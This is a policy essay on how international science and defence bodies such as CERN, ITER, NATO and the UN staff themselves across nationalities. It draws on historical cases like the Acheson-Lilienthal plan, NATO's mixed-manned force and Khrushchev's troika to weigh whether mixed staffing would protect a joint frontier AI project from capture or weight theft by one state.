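# Multinational staffing and divided loyalties in international science and defence bodies, and what they imply for a joint AI project

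## How joint bodies are staffed, and what it means for one state to capture one

Multinational staffing means filling an international organisation's posts with people from all or most of its member states. Nearly every body that governments run jointly does this, from the UN Secretariat to physics laboratories and military headquarters. One reason is fairness, since states that pay want jobs for their people. Another is security. When several states build something powerful together, each has reason to worry that another will end up with it. Having staff from every state might make that harder, but it might also make it easier, because each person has a home government that may want things from them.

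The argument now comes up over proposals for a joint AI project, a single organisation, owned or overseen by several governments, that would develop frontier AI models (the most capable of their day). Such a project is often called a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. According to GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first publicly suggested the idea in 2017. It remains unclear whether the phrase means pooling resources to train frontier models, building socially useful applications or doing safety research, and whether there would be one site or many. The worry about takeover is most serious for a project that trains frontier models, because it would have the most worth taking.

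### The people inside

The people who work in a joint body have different employers. An international civil servant is employed by the body and must take no instructions from any government. A secondee is a government employee on loan for a fixed term, who goes back afterwards. National delegates sit on the body's council, where they openly represent their states and take instructions from them as part of the job. Visiting users work with the body's equipment while a university or laboratory elsewhere pays them, and contractors answer to a company. For this report, the most important facts about any of these people are who can end their job and where they expect to work next.

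CERN employs roughly 2,500 people, most of them engineers and technicians who build and run the accelerators. Its figures for the end of 2024 add up to another 12,406 visiting users, grouped by the country of their home institute, not by nationality (CERN, 2025). The United States is only an observer at CERN, but American institutes had 2,101 users, more than the institutes of any member state. About a third of all users came from institutes outside the member and associate member states, including 472 from institutes in China.

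CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) puts the laboratory under a council of up to two delegates from each member state. Each state has one vote, however much it pays. Most decisions need a simple majority, but the budget and the choice of Director-General need two thirds. CERN also partly frees its employees from their home states' control. Slides from CERN (2017) list an internal tax in place of national income tax, immunity from national courts, and CERN's own health and pension schemes. These schemes are the employees' only social protection, and their home states have no control over the pensions.

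Many of the people building ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in the south of France, do not work for its central organisation. ITER's members are China, India, Japan, Korea, Russia, the United States and the European Union, which takes part through Euratom, its atomic energy community. The central organisation assembles the machine and will operate it, but members supply about 90% of the components as in-kind contributions, which are finished parts instead of money. The ITER Organization's *WAAS Talks on Science for Human Security* (2026) puts the EU's share of these contributions at five elevenths and each other member's at one eleventh. Each member procures its parts through a Domestic Agency with its own employees and budget, according to the ITER Organization's *2023 ITER Annual Report*.

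The ITER Agreement, whose text accompanies the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), provides for a central staff of direct employees and secondees, on appointments of up to five years. The Director-General is to hire on qualifications while keeping an "adequate distribution" of posts in relation to what members contribute. At the end of 2025, according to the ITER Organization's *Report on Human Resources 2025* (2026), the distribution looked like this (the percentages for contributions and for the combined total are arithmetic):

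| Member | Share of in-kind contributions | Staff | Project associates | Share of staff and associates combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 45.5% | 684 | 25 | 54.1% |
| Russia | 9.1% | 103 | 16 | 9.1% |
| China | 9.1% | 100 | 15 | 8.8% |
| Korea | 9.1% | 73 | 6 | 6.0% |
| Japan | 9.1% | 58 | 5 | 4.8% |
| United States | 9.1% | 42 | 0 | 3.2% |
| India | 9.1% | 19 | 152 | 13.0% |

Another 13 staff came from Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Secondment, which the treaty puts alongside direct employment, has nearly disappeared, and only 5 of the 1,092 staff were secondees. Project associates also work at ITER, under agreements with their home institutes. India has almost no one on the payroll, but it has the second-largest contingent when its associates are included. A government would therefore learn little from the payroll alone about how many of a rival's people work inside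 a joint body.

NATO, the Western military alliance, still uses secondment. About 1,000 civilians, all nationals of member states, work under the Secretary General in a body that NATO's *International Staff* describes as serving the national delegations at headquarters in Brussels. A separate International Military Staff of about 500 (NATO, 2026) supports the alliance's Military Committee. It combines civilians with military personnel lent by member states, according to NATO's *International Military Staff*. The committee's members also have their own national staffs, which vary in size, according to NATO's *Who's who?*, so an officer serving the whole alliance may work near a compatriot who serves only their own country. Outside Brussels, the alliance's commands have integrated staffs, in which officers of several nations fill posts in a single chain of command.

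Governments have more control over their secondees than over career staff. One vacancy notice under NATO's civilian personnel rules caps a secondee's time in the post at six years and requires the national authority to agree to any renewal. A government that dislikes how its secondee has behaved can therefore block renewal.

### The rule of independence

The idea of an official who serves no government goes back to the League of Nations. Earlier conferences had usually relied on national officials, each paid by his own government and answering to it. In 1919 the League's first Secretary-General, the British diplomat Eric Drummond, chose instead to recruit a single staff whom the League appointed and paid, and who owed their official duty to the League alone. The great powers soon weakened this principle by treating the posts just beneath his as theirs to fill.

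Article 100 of the United Nations Charter, adopted in 1945, bars staff from seeking or receiving instructions from any government or other outside authority, and commits member states not to try to influence them. New staff also sign a declaration promising to act with only the organisation's interests in view and to accept no government's instructions about their work. Later treaties repeat Article 100's wording almost unchanged. The CERN and ITER treaties both describe the responsibilities of staff as "exclusively international in character" and contain the same ban on instructions and influence.

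The rules on the independence of UN staff include no way to check whether anyone complies. Article 100 of the UN Charter sets no penalty for a government that breaks its promise not to influence staff. The Soviet Union never accepted that an official could be neutral between states, and it kept some control over its nationals in the Secretariat.

Article 101 makes efficiency, competence and integrity the "paramount consideration" in hiring, but the Secretary-General must also pay due regard to recruiting on as wide a geographical basis as possible. The order of the two clauses suggests that merit wins when they conflict. In practice, the second clause gives a government that is short of posts a legitimate reason to press for its own candidates, and a candidate hired through that pressure starts the job indebted to the government. Yet anyone who hopes that a mixed staff will guard against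 takeover needs somebody from each member state in the positions that matter, even if the best-qualified applicants all come from one country. That could easily happen in a field where a few firms in one or two states employ most of the experts.

Staff who are independent of each member government can still depend on all of them together. In June 2026 the ITER Council, on which the members sit, ordered staff cuts. The fullest account comes from an interested party, Renouveau & Démocratie, which represents European Commission staff. In *Staff reductions decided at the ITER Organization (IO) in July 2026* (2026), the group reports that management expected to lose about 6–8% of positions because of a forecast shortfall of some €170 million a year. By its chronology, the Council approved less generous dismissal terms at the same meeting, and staff had termination decisions by 31 July. In that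 account, the cuts had nothing to do with loyalty. Still, staff who are appointed for five years or less, on terms the members can change midway, have reason to maintain good relations with a possible next employer at home.

### What capture means

In this report, a member state captures a joint body when it gains control of the body's assets, decisions or knowledge against the agreed terms. A treaty may give one member more than the rest, and a member that uses what the treaty gives it has not captured the body. At ITER, for example, Council decisions on safety and licensing need the agreement of Euratom, the host, and the organisation hands the facilities to France for decommissioning after the experiments end. The other members agreed to both terms, so neither is capture. It would be capture if French police occupied the site halfway through the experiments and expelled the foreign staff.

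The crudest way for a state to capture a joint body is to seize its assets. Usually only the host can do this, because the other members have no police on the spot. Treaties offer some protection on paper. CERN's premises are inviolable, and ITER's property has immunities in every member's territory. But a state that has decided to break the main agreement will probably break the clause on immunities too. In a joint AI project, the assets would be the computing centre and the model weights, which are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

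A member steers a joint body when it leaves the assets in place but gets the body to decide as it wishes, by means the others never agreed to. ITER's formal voting rules leave little room for this. The Council must be unanimous to appoint the Director-General, adopt the staff regulations or set the total budget. Where it decides by weighted vote, the weights reflect contributions, and Europe, the largest contributor, supplies less than half. A state that wanted to steer ITER would do better to influence the people who draft the options or choose which test results the Council sees. It might also threaten to withhold a component that nobody else makes.

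A member can also take home knowledge that the partners had agreed to keep inside the body or to share only on certain conditions. CERN has almost nothing to lose this way, since its convention rules out work for military requirements and obliges it to publish its results or make them generally available. ITER's members likewise undertake to support the widest appropriate dissemination of what they generate. A joint AI project that kept its weights secret would have much more to lose. Theft would also be harder to spot than the theft of equipment such as a magnet, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

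The same employees affect each of these risks differently. A foreign engineer makes it harder for the host to seize the site. She also makes it harder for a state to steer the body, unless she is the one steering it. But she is the most obvious route for knowledge to leak. Anyone arguing for or against mixed staffing has to weigh these effects against each other, and the balance will depend on which loss the partners fear most.

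### Notice, tell, refuse

A mixed staff has no troops and no vote in the council, so any protection it gives the members comes from its people's ability to notice that something is wrong, tell their governments, or refuse to take part.

Staff need access and competence to notice that one state is capturing a joint body. The 42 Americans on ITER's staff can't see all of its work, and a secret project would divide its work into compartments, which are sets of information or work areas open only to named people. But one well-placed person may be enough to notice.

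UN staff rules forbid employees to pass non-public information to any government without authority, so an employee who warns her government that another member is taking over the organisation breaches her duties as an international civil servant, even though she is protecting the organisation. She could go to its head instead, but that doesn't help if he is part of the problem. Delegates are free to tell their governments whatever they learn, but they see much less than staff do. ITER's Council, for example, normally meets twice a year and depends heavily on what the staff show it. Secondees come closest to having both the access to notice a takeover and the freedom to report it, but their ties to their governments would also make them useful as spies.

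A few replaceable staff can notice that one state is capturing a joint body, but refusing to work is effective only if those who refuse are numerous or irreplaceable. Military planners use the term "mixed manning" for deliberately crewing a ship, aircraft or facility with several nationalities so that none can operate it alone. Without some such arrangement, the remaining staff can carry on after a walkout. It is doubtful how far this would work for AI, because training a model takes a large team but running a finished one takes far fewer people, whom the captor could supply.

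How useful these three abilities would be in a joint AI project depends on questions of fact, and the records of other joint bodies provide evidence on them. One is whose instructions staff actually follow once they have signed the declaration. Another is whether partners can trust each other's vetting, the background investigation that decides whether a person may see secret material. States normally vet their own nationals, so each partner's secrets are only as safe as the most careless investigation by any partner. A third is what knowledge staff take home when they leave, and how useful it is without the machines and colleagues they leave behind.

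A hostile majority, a stronger partner or a change in the law could also shut a participant out of a joint body. The ITER Agreement has articles on accession and withdrawal but none on expulsion, and in September 2026 Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reported that Russia still had its place in the project despite EU sanctions. Partners in a secret AI project would have to decide beforehand whether they wanted it to be this hard to remove a member that had become an adversary.

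## The view that a mixed staff stops any one state from taking over

The United States produced a detailed version of this view in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Secretary of State James Byrnes had asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare an American position for talks at the United Nations. The committee passed the problem to five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. They wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would own and run all the world's dangerous nuclear work.

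### The argument of 1946

The consultants first considered leaving nuclear industry in national hands, under a treaty against bombs that international inspectors would enforce. They agreed unanimously that inspection alone would not be enough. Peaceful and military work share many of the same steps, so inspectors at a legal plant would have to find out what its owner meant to do with the product. By one estimate, a single diffusion plant for enriching uranium would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. The consultants doubted that good scientists would want such work. An agency that only inspected would also fall behind the field, and its inspectors could not search intelligently for a factory that used a principle they didn't know about.

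So Barnard and colleagues proposed to take the dangerous activities away from states. Only the Authority would mine uranium, enrich it, run the reactors that make plutonium or do research on atomic explosives. States and companies would keep the safer work, such as research with small reactors, under licence. This makes cheating much easier to recognise. If only the Authority may mine uranium, anybody else's mine is illegal whatever the ore is for, and the consultants called its mere existence a "red light".

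The Authority would be "manned by and representing all nations", and the consultants expected it to attract people an inspectorate would not, because it would do research and build things. Those people would know enough to recognise a new route to a bomb. By working in mines, refineries and laboratories around the world, they would also learn a good deal about what was going on nearby without formally inspecting anyone. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* recommended giving much weight to national distribution in recruitment. The consultants thought a staff from many countries would help to give each government "a sense of intimate relations" with the Authority, so that no government felt shut out of an organisation on which its safety depended.

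The consultants did not expect the staff to stop a state from seizing the plants on its territory. Nor did they expect much from a United Nations guard, which could be "little more than a token" against the host country's army. They proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among nations so that none had an advantage. If one state seized the plants within its borders, the others would have similar plants within theirs.

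The consultants also wanted to delay any military benefit from a seizure. The Authority would keep its stocks small and, where it could, "denature" them, which meant treating the material so nobody could use it in a bomb without a further industrial process. Under these conditions, the consultants estimated that a state would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough weapons to affect a war. Everyone would know about the seizure at once, so other nations would have that time to prepare.

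This is a strong argument, but it depends more on where the plants are than on who staffs them. If the Authority had hired only Swiss engineers, the protection against seizure would be nearly the same, because it comes from having other plants in other countries. Governments would trust the Authority less from day to day, though, since they would all have to take the word of the Swiss for what was happening inside. In the 1946 plan, then, a mixed staff mainly lets governments know what the organisation is doing, which is useful but falls short of preventing capture.

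American officials later applied similar reasoning to a more modest idea, a pool of nuclear material under the United Nations. A State Department paper argued that states would depend less on the pool's safeguards if they contributed only small amounts, because each could use its own stockpile against anyone who tried to seize the common one. Securing the pool would be a much more serious matter if states handed over most of what they had. If a joint AI project replaced its members' own frontier work, they would be in the same position as states that had given up most of their stockpiles.

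The 1946 plan would also have given the United States an early advantage, because the balance of plants would take years to build and the existing plants would stay on US soil in the meantime. In its section on this transition, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* assured the US government that if the plan broke down along the way, the country would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". That gave other governments, which could also read the report, good reason to hesitate. The United States took a revised version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations, where the Soviet Union refused it, and the Authority was never created.

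### NATO's mixed crews

NATO came closer to relying on the staff themselves to stop any one state from taking over. By 1960 its European members were uneasy that they had so little say over the American nuclear weapons meant to defend them. General Lauris Norstad, the alliance's supreme commander in Europe, had suggested giving NATO its own mobile missiles on land. Robert Bowie, a former head of policy planning at the State Department, proposed putting the missiles at sea.

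In a later account held by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, Bowie described two stages. The United States would first commit some submarines with Polaris missiles to NATO. Members would then jointly pay for, own and control a second force, with crews of mixed nationality. He called sea-basing and mixed manning "essential features", intended partly to "prevent national withdrawal of components". A ship at sea, unlike a missile site on land, has no host country to seize it, and if its crew comes from many countries, no single government can count on the crew to obey an order to come home.

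*Details Of Nuclear Force Proposals* (1963), a March report in the New Zealand newspaper the Press, described two forces then under discussion. In the first, British bombers and American submarines would serve NATO's commander but keep their national crews, and either government could take back its own forces whenever it believed its supreme national interests required this. The second was the Multilateral Force, or MLF. It would have about 200 Polaris missiles on 26 or more surface ships, probably converted cargo vessels, and NATO or a consortium of its members would own both ships and missiles. Its mixed crews were meant to prevent any one government from withdrawing forces, as the first scheme allowed.

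President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had already promised their "best endeavours" to develop a multilateral force when they met at Nassau in December 1962, according to *Multilateral NATO Nuclear Force* in Hansard, the official record of the British Parliament. The Americans at first talked about submarines. According to Time's *Multibafflement*, they then abruptly switched to surface ships, which the magazine thought would have little strategic value.

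Even if a mixed crew could stop one government from taking a ship away, it would not necessarily control the missiles. For that the planners relied on a veto, which each partner would have over the missiles' use in the version that Time described. People on board would have to carry out the veto. Hansard (1963) records that in April 1963 the British defence minister, Peter Thorneycroft, told an MP, Mr Cronin, that NATO was still studying the mixed-manned force and had taken no decision. Cronin then asked whether the officers who authenticated an order to fire would be of mixed nationalities. These were the posts that mattered, because seven nationalities in the engine room and galley would protect nobody if the few officers with the firing codes all came from one country.

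### The trial on the Claude V. Ricketts

From June 1964 to the end of 1965, the US Navy tried out a mixed crew on the guided-missile destroyer USS Claude V. Ricketts. The fullest account is *Mixed Manning Demonstration Was a Success*, a 2006 magazine article on thebignickel.navy, a website about the ship. Sailors from West Germany, Italy, Greece, Britain, the Netherlands and Turkey joined 174 Americans. The foreign sailors trained at home and in US Navy schools, then spent several weeks alongside the Americans they were replacing. Everyone used English. The men slept in quarters assigned by division, not by nationality. A typical watch on the bridge had an Italian officer in charge, a Dutch deputy, a German at the helm and a British boatswain's mate. When a sailor broke the rules, the captain and the senior officer from the sailor's own country dealt with him together.

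The Navy's policy was that no nation should supply more than 40% of any department. Such a limit matters more than the number of nations on board, because it directly affects whether one nation's sailors could run the ship without the rest. But the article says foreigners made up half the crew, so the other half was American. The N.Z. Press Association's *Mixed-Manning "Feasible"*, a news report of July 1965, gives a total crew of 300, which would work out to 58% American. Either way, the limit cannot have held for Americans in every department. Perhaps it applied only to the allies, or the Navy treated it as a goal. The captain and the executive officer, his second in command, were both American.

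The Navy judged the trial a success. The ship spent five months in the Mediterranean in 1965, and on its return its captain, Commander Thomas Fortson, told the N.Z. Press Association that he was more convinced than ever that mixed manning was militarily feasible. Paul Nitze, the Secretary of the Navy, said the Navy had achieved its objective of demonstrating that men of different nations could handle a complex modern warship smoothly and effectively. Both men were assessing their own service's work, but a crew's failure to cooperate would have been hard to hide for eighteen months. NATO also later put mixed crews on its AWACS radar aircraft.

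None of this shows much about whether a mixed crew can stop one state from taking over. The Ricketts belonged to the United States throughout, carried no Polaris missiles and sailed home to Virginia under an American captain. If Washington had ordered it home early, the foreign sailors would have had no grounds to object. To test the safeguard, the Navy could have put ashore the sailors of every country but one and seen whether those who remained could still sail the ship and operate its weapons. Or it could have given the captain an order that broke the agreed rules and watched who noticed and who refused. The published accounts describe only routine operations and port visits.

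The trial even counts against the lock in one respect. Foreign sailors could take over an American's job after several weeks of handover, so Americans could presumably take the jobs back about as quickly. Interchangeable staff make a ship easier to run, but they also make a takeover easier. The planners of a joint body would have to choose which matters more, at least in the few posts on which the lock depends.

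The MLF, however, would have differed from the Ricketts in ways that favoured Bowie's idea. NATO or a consortium would have owned the ships, so a captain who took one home would have been openly breaking an agreement. If no country had supplied more than 40% of a crew, one country's sailors would have had to overpower the rest or sail short-handed past allied navies. That seems a fairly good defence against one government quietly recalling a ship, but a weaker one against two large members acting together, since they could have supplied 80% of the crew between them.

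### Who could fire, and why the plan died

The United States never proposed to rely on mixed crews alone. At a meeting of President Eisenhower's National Security Council, Defense Secretary Thomas Gates explained that five American submarines would go under NATO control only after the alliance had agreed to a force of 100 missiles and put that under NATO control too. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 467th Meeting of the National Security Council*, Eisenhower thought the United States needed the right to sell nuclear weapons to allies. American law did not then allow such sales.

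Officials also thought about physical control of the warheads. One study of nuclear weapons in NATO, held by the National Security Archive, suggested that the United States should always have its own vehicles for evacuating warheads in an emergency and its own means of destroying them. The study may not have been written with the MLF in mind, but it shows that the United States, when it thought about sharing its weapons, wanted a way to get them back that did not depend on anyone else's cooperation.

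The political dispute that did most to sink the plan for a mixed-crew nuclear force was over who would give the crew its orders, which mixing nationalities could not resolve. The Spectator (1963), a British weekly, complained that the Americans were discussing a system of control while fully intending to keep a veto, and that the Germans were openly arguing for majority voting. If the Americans kept their veto, West Germany would pay for a nuclear force that it still could not use without American consent. If they gave it up, a scheme meant to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons would become the first transfer of such weapons from one authority to another.

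Support faded while the Ricketts was still at sea. In June 1964 Britain put forward ideas for the mixed manning of land-based nuclear weapons alongside the American plan, according to Hansard (1964). It then offered a broader alternative, *Atlantic Nuclear Force Her Majesty's Government Proposal* (1964), which also included a mixed-manned element. France stayed out. In December 1964 President Johnson stopped pressing the allies for an agreement. By February 1965 even the West German government, which had committed itself heavily to mixed manning and joint ownership, seemed content to shelve the question with an election approaching, according to an American document in the National Security Archive (1965).

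Bowie's idea that a mixed crew would stop any one state from taking over remains untested. The allies abandoned the MLF before they had built a single ship for it, for reasons that had little to do with the sailors, so its end doesn't show that the idea failed. Some people cite the Ricketts in the idea's favour, but the Ricketts succeeded at something else and doesn't show that the idea works.

### Proposals for an AI laboratory

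*Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues, May 2022) set out an early plan for a joint AI laboratory. Written on behalf of Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, it proposed a Multilateral AI Research Institute that the United States and "like-minded" allies would establish, fund and govern together. The institute would still be based at an American university, with the US National Science Foundation as its main sponsor. Member governments would sign a founding agreement that covered research security and integrity, among other things.

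People from several countries would work at the institute's own laboratory or come for residencies and fellowships. Zhang and colleagues' reasons for bringing them together concerned the quality and values of the research. They argued that AI research needs expensive computing, varied data and scarce experts, and they hoped democracies could show that AI need not serve authoritarian ends. They also said the institute would reinforce American leadership as an international hub for AI research, which is unlikely to reassure partners who fear a takeover by the host. But they were planning a research institute shared by friendly countries, much smaller than CERN and with much less worth stealing than a frontier laboratory.

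Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, proposes a more ambitious project, in which staff would play a more direct part in preventing capture. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he proposes that many countries and companies pool their resources in one civilian effort, possibly spread over several sites. It would start with secure chips and data centres, then move to safety research, and only then train models well beyond human ability. Ideally, he thinks, the United States would lead from the start, with close allies and the main chip-making countries joining early. He hopes that every country, including China, would eventually take part.

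Brundage wants the project to invest heavily in protecting whistleblowers, so that staff could quickly disprove any false claim by its leaders about who had access to the technology. This adds legal and organisational support to the 1946 idea of a staff that keeps the outside world informed. But he would also try dividing the project's algorithmic secrets among its people, so that no leaker or defector could take very much. The two aims conflict, because people who see only part of the project are less able to spot a lie about the whole. Brundage recognises that too much division might make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project, and he suggests piloting the approach before relying on it.

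Brundage's test for success is that nobody could remove the model weights "without a highly visible series of decisions with many people involved". He sets no rule about those people's nationality, which seems a real gap. Requiring ten officials to approve a transfer protects well against one corrupt official, but poorly against the government of the lead country if all ten are its citizens, since it can put the same legal and patriotic pressure on each of them. Brundage does worry about this government's involvement in security tests. He suggests that the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, might regularly attack the project's defences, but admits that this could look like capture by the national security state, or become it. The agency would also learn where the defences were weakest. Including foreign staff among the ten officials and among those who watch the tests would address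 both worries, though other writers would rather rely on weighted votes and kill switches.

The people in these posts would also have a harder job than the staff of the Atomic Development Authority. The consultants of 1946 could accept that a state might seize a plant, because the state would still need a year or more to make a useful number of weapons with it. A leading AI power could run copied weights on hardware it already has, so the foreign staff's warnings might reach their governments too late for them to prevent much.

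## The view that staff serve their own states and carry secrets home

One view of multinational staffing is that people who answer to their own governments will tilt a joint body's decisions towards home and take its secrets there, whatever they have promised. The opposing view, that a mixed crew is safe, also relies on its sailors answering to different governments. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev made the case about biased decisions at the United Nations in 1960, and the concern about secrets now comes up in arguments about how to keep states from stealing AI models.

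### Khrushchev's plan for three heads

In July 1960 the Security Council authorised the UN Secretary-General, Dag Hammarskjöld of Sweden, to give military help to the newly independent Congo. The province of Katanga had just declared its secession, and the central government then split into rival camps, each with supporters among the UN's members. Hammarskjöld had to decide what the UN's troops should do, and the Soviet Union accused him of siding with the colonial powers.

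According to the United Nations record, Khrushchev told the General Assembly on 23 September that the Western powers usually secured a Secretary-General who suited them and that the staffing of the whole organisation was one-sided. He proposed abolishing the post and replacing its holder with three people, one each for the Western military alliances, the socialist states and the neutral states. The plan became known as the troika, after the Russian team of three horses.

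Khrushchev gave the general argument ten days later, at the United Nations' *882nd Plenary Meeting* (1960). He said Hammarskjöld should resign, but that a worthier successor would not solve the problem, because nobody could impartially represent three groups of states. He applied this to his own side too, saying the West would have no faith in a Secretary-General from a socialist country, "and that would be understandable". He also asked who would command the international armed forces that both blocs expected to set up after disarmament. If the Secretary-General did, he argued, the fate of millions would depend on one man's conscience, and capitalists, communists and neutrals each had their own code of ethics.

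The plan served Soviet interests. The Soviet Union could not command a majority in the Assembly, but as Time pointed out, the three heads would have to be unanimous, which gave Moscow a veto at every step. Khrushchev answered that the three would have to find decisions that took account of everyone, since the West could no longer impose one-sided decisions by force. That may be how great powers negotiate, but troops in the field need orders even when those powers disagree.

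Khrushchev seems to have said much the same in private. In the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Conversation Record of N.S. Khrushchev with G.A. Nasser in New York* (1960), he calls the Secretary-General a tool of American interests. This is weak evidence of sincerity, because he was speaking to the Egyptian president, whose support he presumably wanted. The neutral states did not rally to him, even though they stood to gain a third of the executive. In an account from New York that October, held by the same archive, he complained that Guinea's president had stayed vague on the question, evidently under pressure from the leaders of Yugoslavia, Ghana and India. He still told President Kennedy at Vienna in 1961 that the troika was not negotiable.

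The troika would in effect have applied mixed manning to the top job. It would have protected the UN quite well against takeover by one bloc, since none of the three heads could have acted alone. It would also have kept the UN from acting on anything the blocs disagreed about. Khrushchev therefore accepted mixing nationalities, but he thought the people chosen should represent their states openly and hold vetoes. That would have turned the head of the staff into a second, smaller council.

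### Hammarskjöld's reply

Hammarskjöld refused to resign. He told the Assembly that a Secretary-General should leave if he weakened the office and stay if it could not otherwise survive. The Soviet Union had made clear that it did not want to elect a successor, so his departure would have left the post empty.

Hammarskjöld (1961) gave a fuller answer the following spring in *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*, a lecture at Oxford on 30 May. The American columnist Walter Lippmann had interviewed Khrushchev in Moscow and quoted him as saying that "while there are neutral countries, there are no neutral men". Lippmann concluded that the Soviet government now regarded the impartial international official as a fiction. Hammarskjöld took this seriously, partly because he had met the same attitude among non-communists.

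Hammarskjöld replied by separating two meanings of neutrality. League of Nations officials were neutral in that they kept out of political controversy and left every contested choice to governments. The UN Charter made this impossible for the Secretary-General, because it lets the Security Council and the General Assembly give him political tasks. Governments often agreed on only the barest instructions and then could not agree on what those meant. His mandate in the Congo required him to act in consultation with a government that soon had several claimants. He thought that doing nothing until the members agreed would have been a breach of duty.

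In the other sense, an official is neutral if no national interest or ideology influences what he does. He has to know his own leanings and check that they do not affect his actions, as Hammarskjöld pointed out every judge must, but he does not have to be "a neuter" without sympathies or ideals. At a press conference two weeks later, Hammarskjöld accepted that there might be no neutral man, but insisted that there was "neutral action by the right kind of man".

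This is a good answer to the claim Lippmann reported, because a person who has opinions won't necessarily act on them at work. It is a weaker answer to what Khrushchev said in the Assembly, which was mainly about whom other states could be expected to trust. Khrushchev objected to relying on one man's conscience, and Hammarskjöld ends his lecture by calling the matter a question of conscience. Hammarskjöld may well have been the right kind of man, but a government that doubted it had no way to find out.

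The comparison with judges also helps Hammarskjöld less than it first appears to, because courts do not rely on the judge's conscience alone. Judges generally give reasons in public, higher courts can overturn them, and they are expected to step aside from cases in which they have a stake. Hammarskjöld had partial substitutes for these checks. He reported to the Council and the Assembly, consulted the member states' missions, and set up advisory committees of governments with opposed positions on the Congo and on the UN force in Egypt. These are more reassuring than his appeal to integrity because outsiders could use them to check what he was doing. They would be harder to copy in a joint AI project that kept its work secret.

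### What a secondee stands to lose

In the same lecture, Hammarskjöld also made an argument from incentives, which does not assume that neutrality is impossible. He said that an official whose government has lent him for a year or two is in a different position, psychologically and politically, from one who expects no further career at home. He cited the commission that planned the UN's organisation in 1945, which had concluded that staff could not be expected to put the international interest first if they were "merely detached temporarily from national administrations and dependent upon them for their future".

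Suppose a ministry lends an engineer to a joint body for three years. The ministry will decide her next post and her promotion, it may well pay her pension, and her family may still live in its country. The worst the joint body can do is dismiss her, which sends her back to the ministry early. If she is dismissed for doing what the ministry wanted, that may even help her career. She can guess what would please her superiors there without being told, so a rule against taking instructions misses much of the problem. An oath may weigh on her conscience, but it doesn't change these incentives.

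The UN's founders took this reasoning seriously. They rejected a three-year term for the Secretary-General because it might impair his independence. They also rejected a proposal to choose his deputies the same way he was chosen, which would have made them answerable to the bodies that elected them. In London in 1945, most states voted down a rule requiring a government's consent before the UN could hire its nationals. Hammarskjöld welcomed some secondees, especially for diplomatic or technical tasks, but thought that a staff with more than about a third on short terms would come under serious strain. He gave no calculation for the figure, which seems to be an administrator's rule of thumb.

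Governments can also put pressure on staff they did not second. In 1952 and 1953, American authorities publicly investigated the loyalty of US citizens in the UN Secretariat, on charges that Hammarskjöld described as largely inference. The UN agreed to consider information from governments, partly because it had no investigators of its own. But it held that dismissing someone on a government's suspicion alone would amount to taking instructions. Hammarskjöld said that the United States came to recognise this principle in its procedures.

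The argument is much weaker for an employee with a permanent contract and a pension that her home state cannot affect, as at CERN. It is also weak for someone who does not plan to return home, unless she has relatives there whom the government could threaten. It also holds only if the government cares how she does her job and can find out. A ministry has little reason to care how its national lays cable in an accelerator tunnel. A small state that depends on a joint body may even want its nationals there to be known for fairness, because it would lose more than it gained if everyone cheated.

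A home state's view of its officials probably matters more than the wording of their contracts. Hammarskjöld observed that the governments pressing for more secondment already regarded an international official as a national representative. A government that believes this will tend to choose loyal people, keep their terms short and reward them for serving it, which makes the belief true of its own nationals. A 1985 US Senate report made this kind of accusation against Soviet staff at the UN. It would be a mistake to assume that secondees from every country behave alike.

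AI researchers may have less to fear from their governments than diplomats do, because their next employer is more likely to be a company. This gives a ministry less influence over them, but a company in their home country that works closely with the government could have that influence instead.

Even where the incentive argument is right, a mixed staff can still warn of a takeover, since an engineer who serves her own government will be keen to report one by any other government. The argument is a much stronger objection to relying on staff to keep secrets from their own states.

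### More nationalities, more routes for theft

*Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, a 2025 article in AI Frontiers, considers what security an American "Manhattan Project for AI" would need, and presents people as a greater source of leaks than buildings. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that could automate all cognitive tasks.) Anyone with unrestricted access to a large model's weights could easily copy them, even though they can run to terabytes. The article draws on a report from RAND, an American research institute, that sets out five levels of security. The highest is meant to withstand the most capable state intelligence services, which may assign more than a thousand people to the task. These services could recruit agents at every level of the project's staff while their hackers attacked the network.

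This suggests a case against joint projects, although AI Frontiers does not make it. Each new partner brings in staff whom its own intelligence service can reach through patriotism, the law or their families more easily than a foreign service could. It also does its own vetting, which the other partners cannot fully check. Even if each person is very unlikely to leak, the total risk grows with every person who has access. On this view a national project is safer because it has one vetting service and one set of laws, and none of its staff owes a lawful duty to a foreign government.

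States already act as though they believe something like this. In *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, the law professor Kevin Frazier (2024) doubts that governments would pool their resources in a "CERN for AI" as CERN's founders did. The founders were a few neighbouring European states with a shared purpose and no military work to protect. Governments now treat a lead in AI as a matter of national security, and he finds them guarded even towards friends. Drawing on a Carnegie Endowment study, he says that US law bars Japanese nationals from sensitive US-sponsored research and that American officials doubt Japan's information security. Frazier argues that states will hold back, but he does not try to show that a mixed staff would leak more. He still wants an international body to study AI's risks and publish its findings.

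A national project would not escape the problem by hiring only at home. By one measure that AI Frontiers cites, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China, and background checks on many of the people the project wanted might be impossible to complete. Its managers would have to turn away much of the best talent or accept some of the risk they hoped to avoid. Nationality is also a poor guide to who will leak. Edward Snowden, who took secrets from the NSA, was American. Klaus Fuchs, who came to the wartime bomb project with its British partners, spied for the Soviet Union, which had no part in the project.

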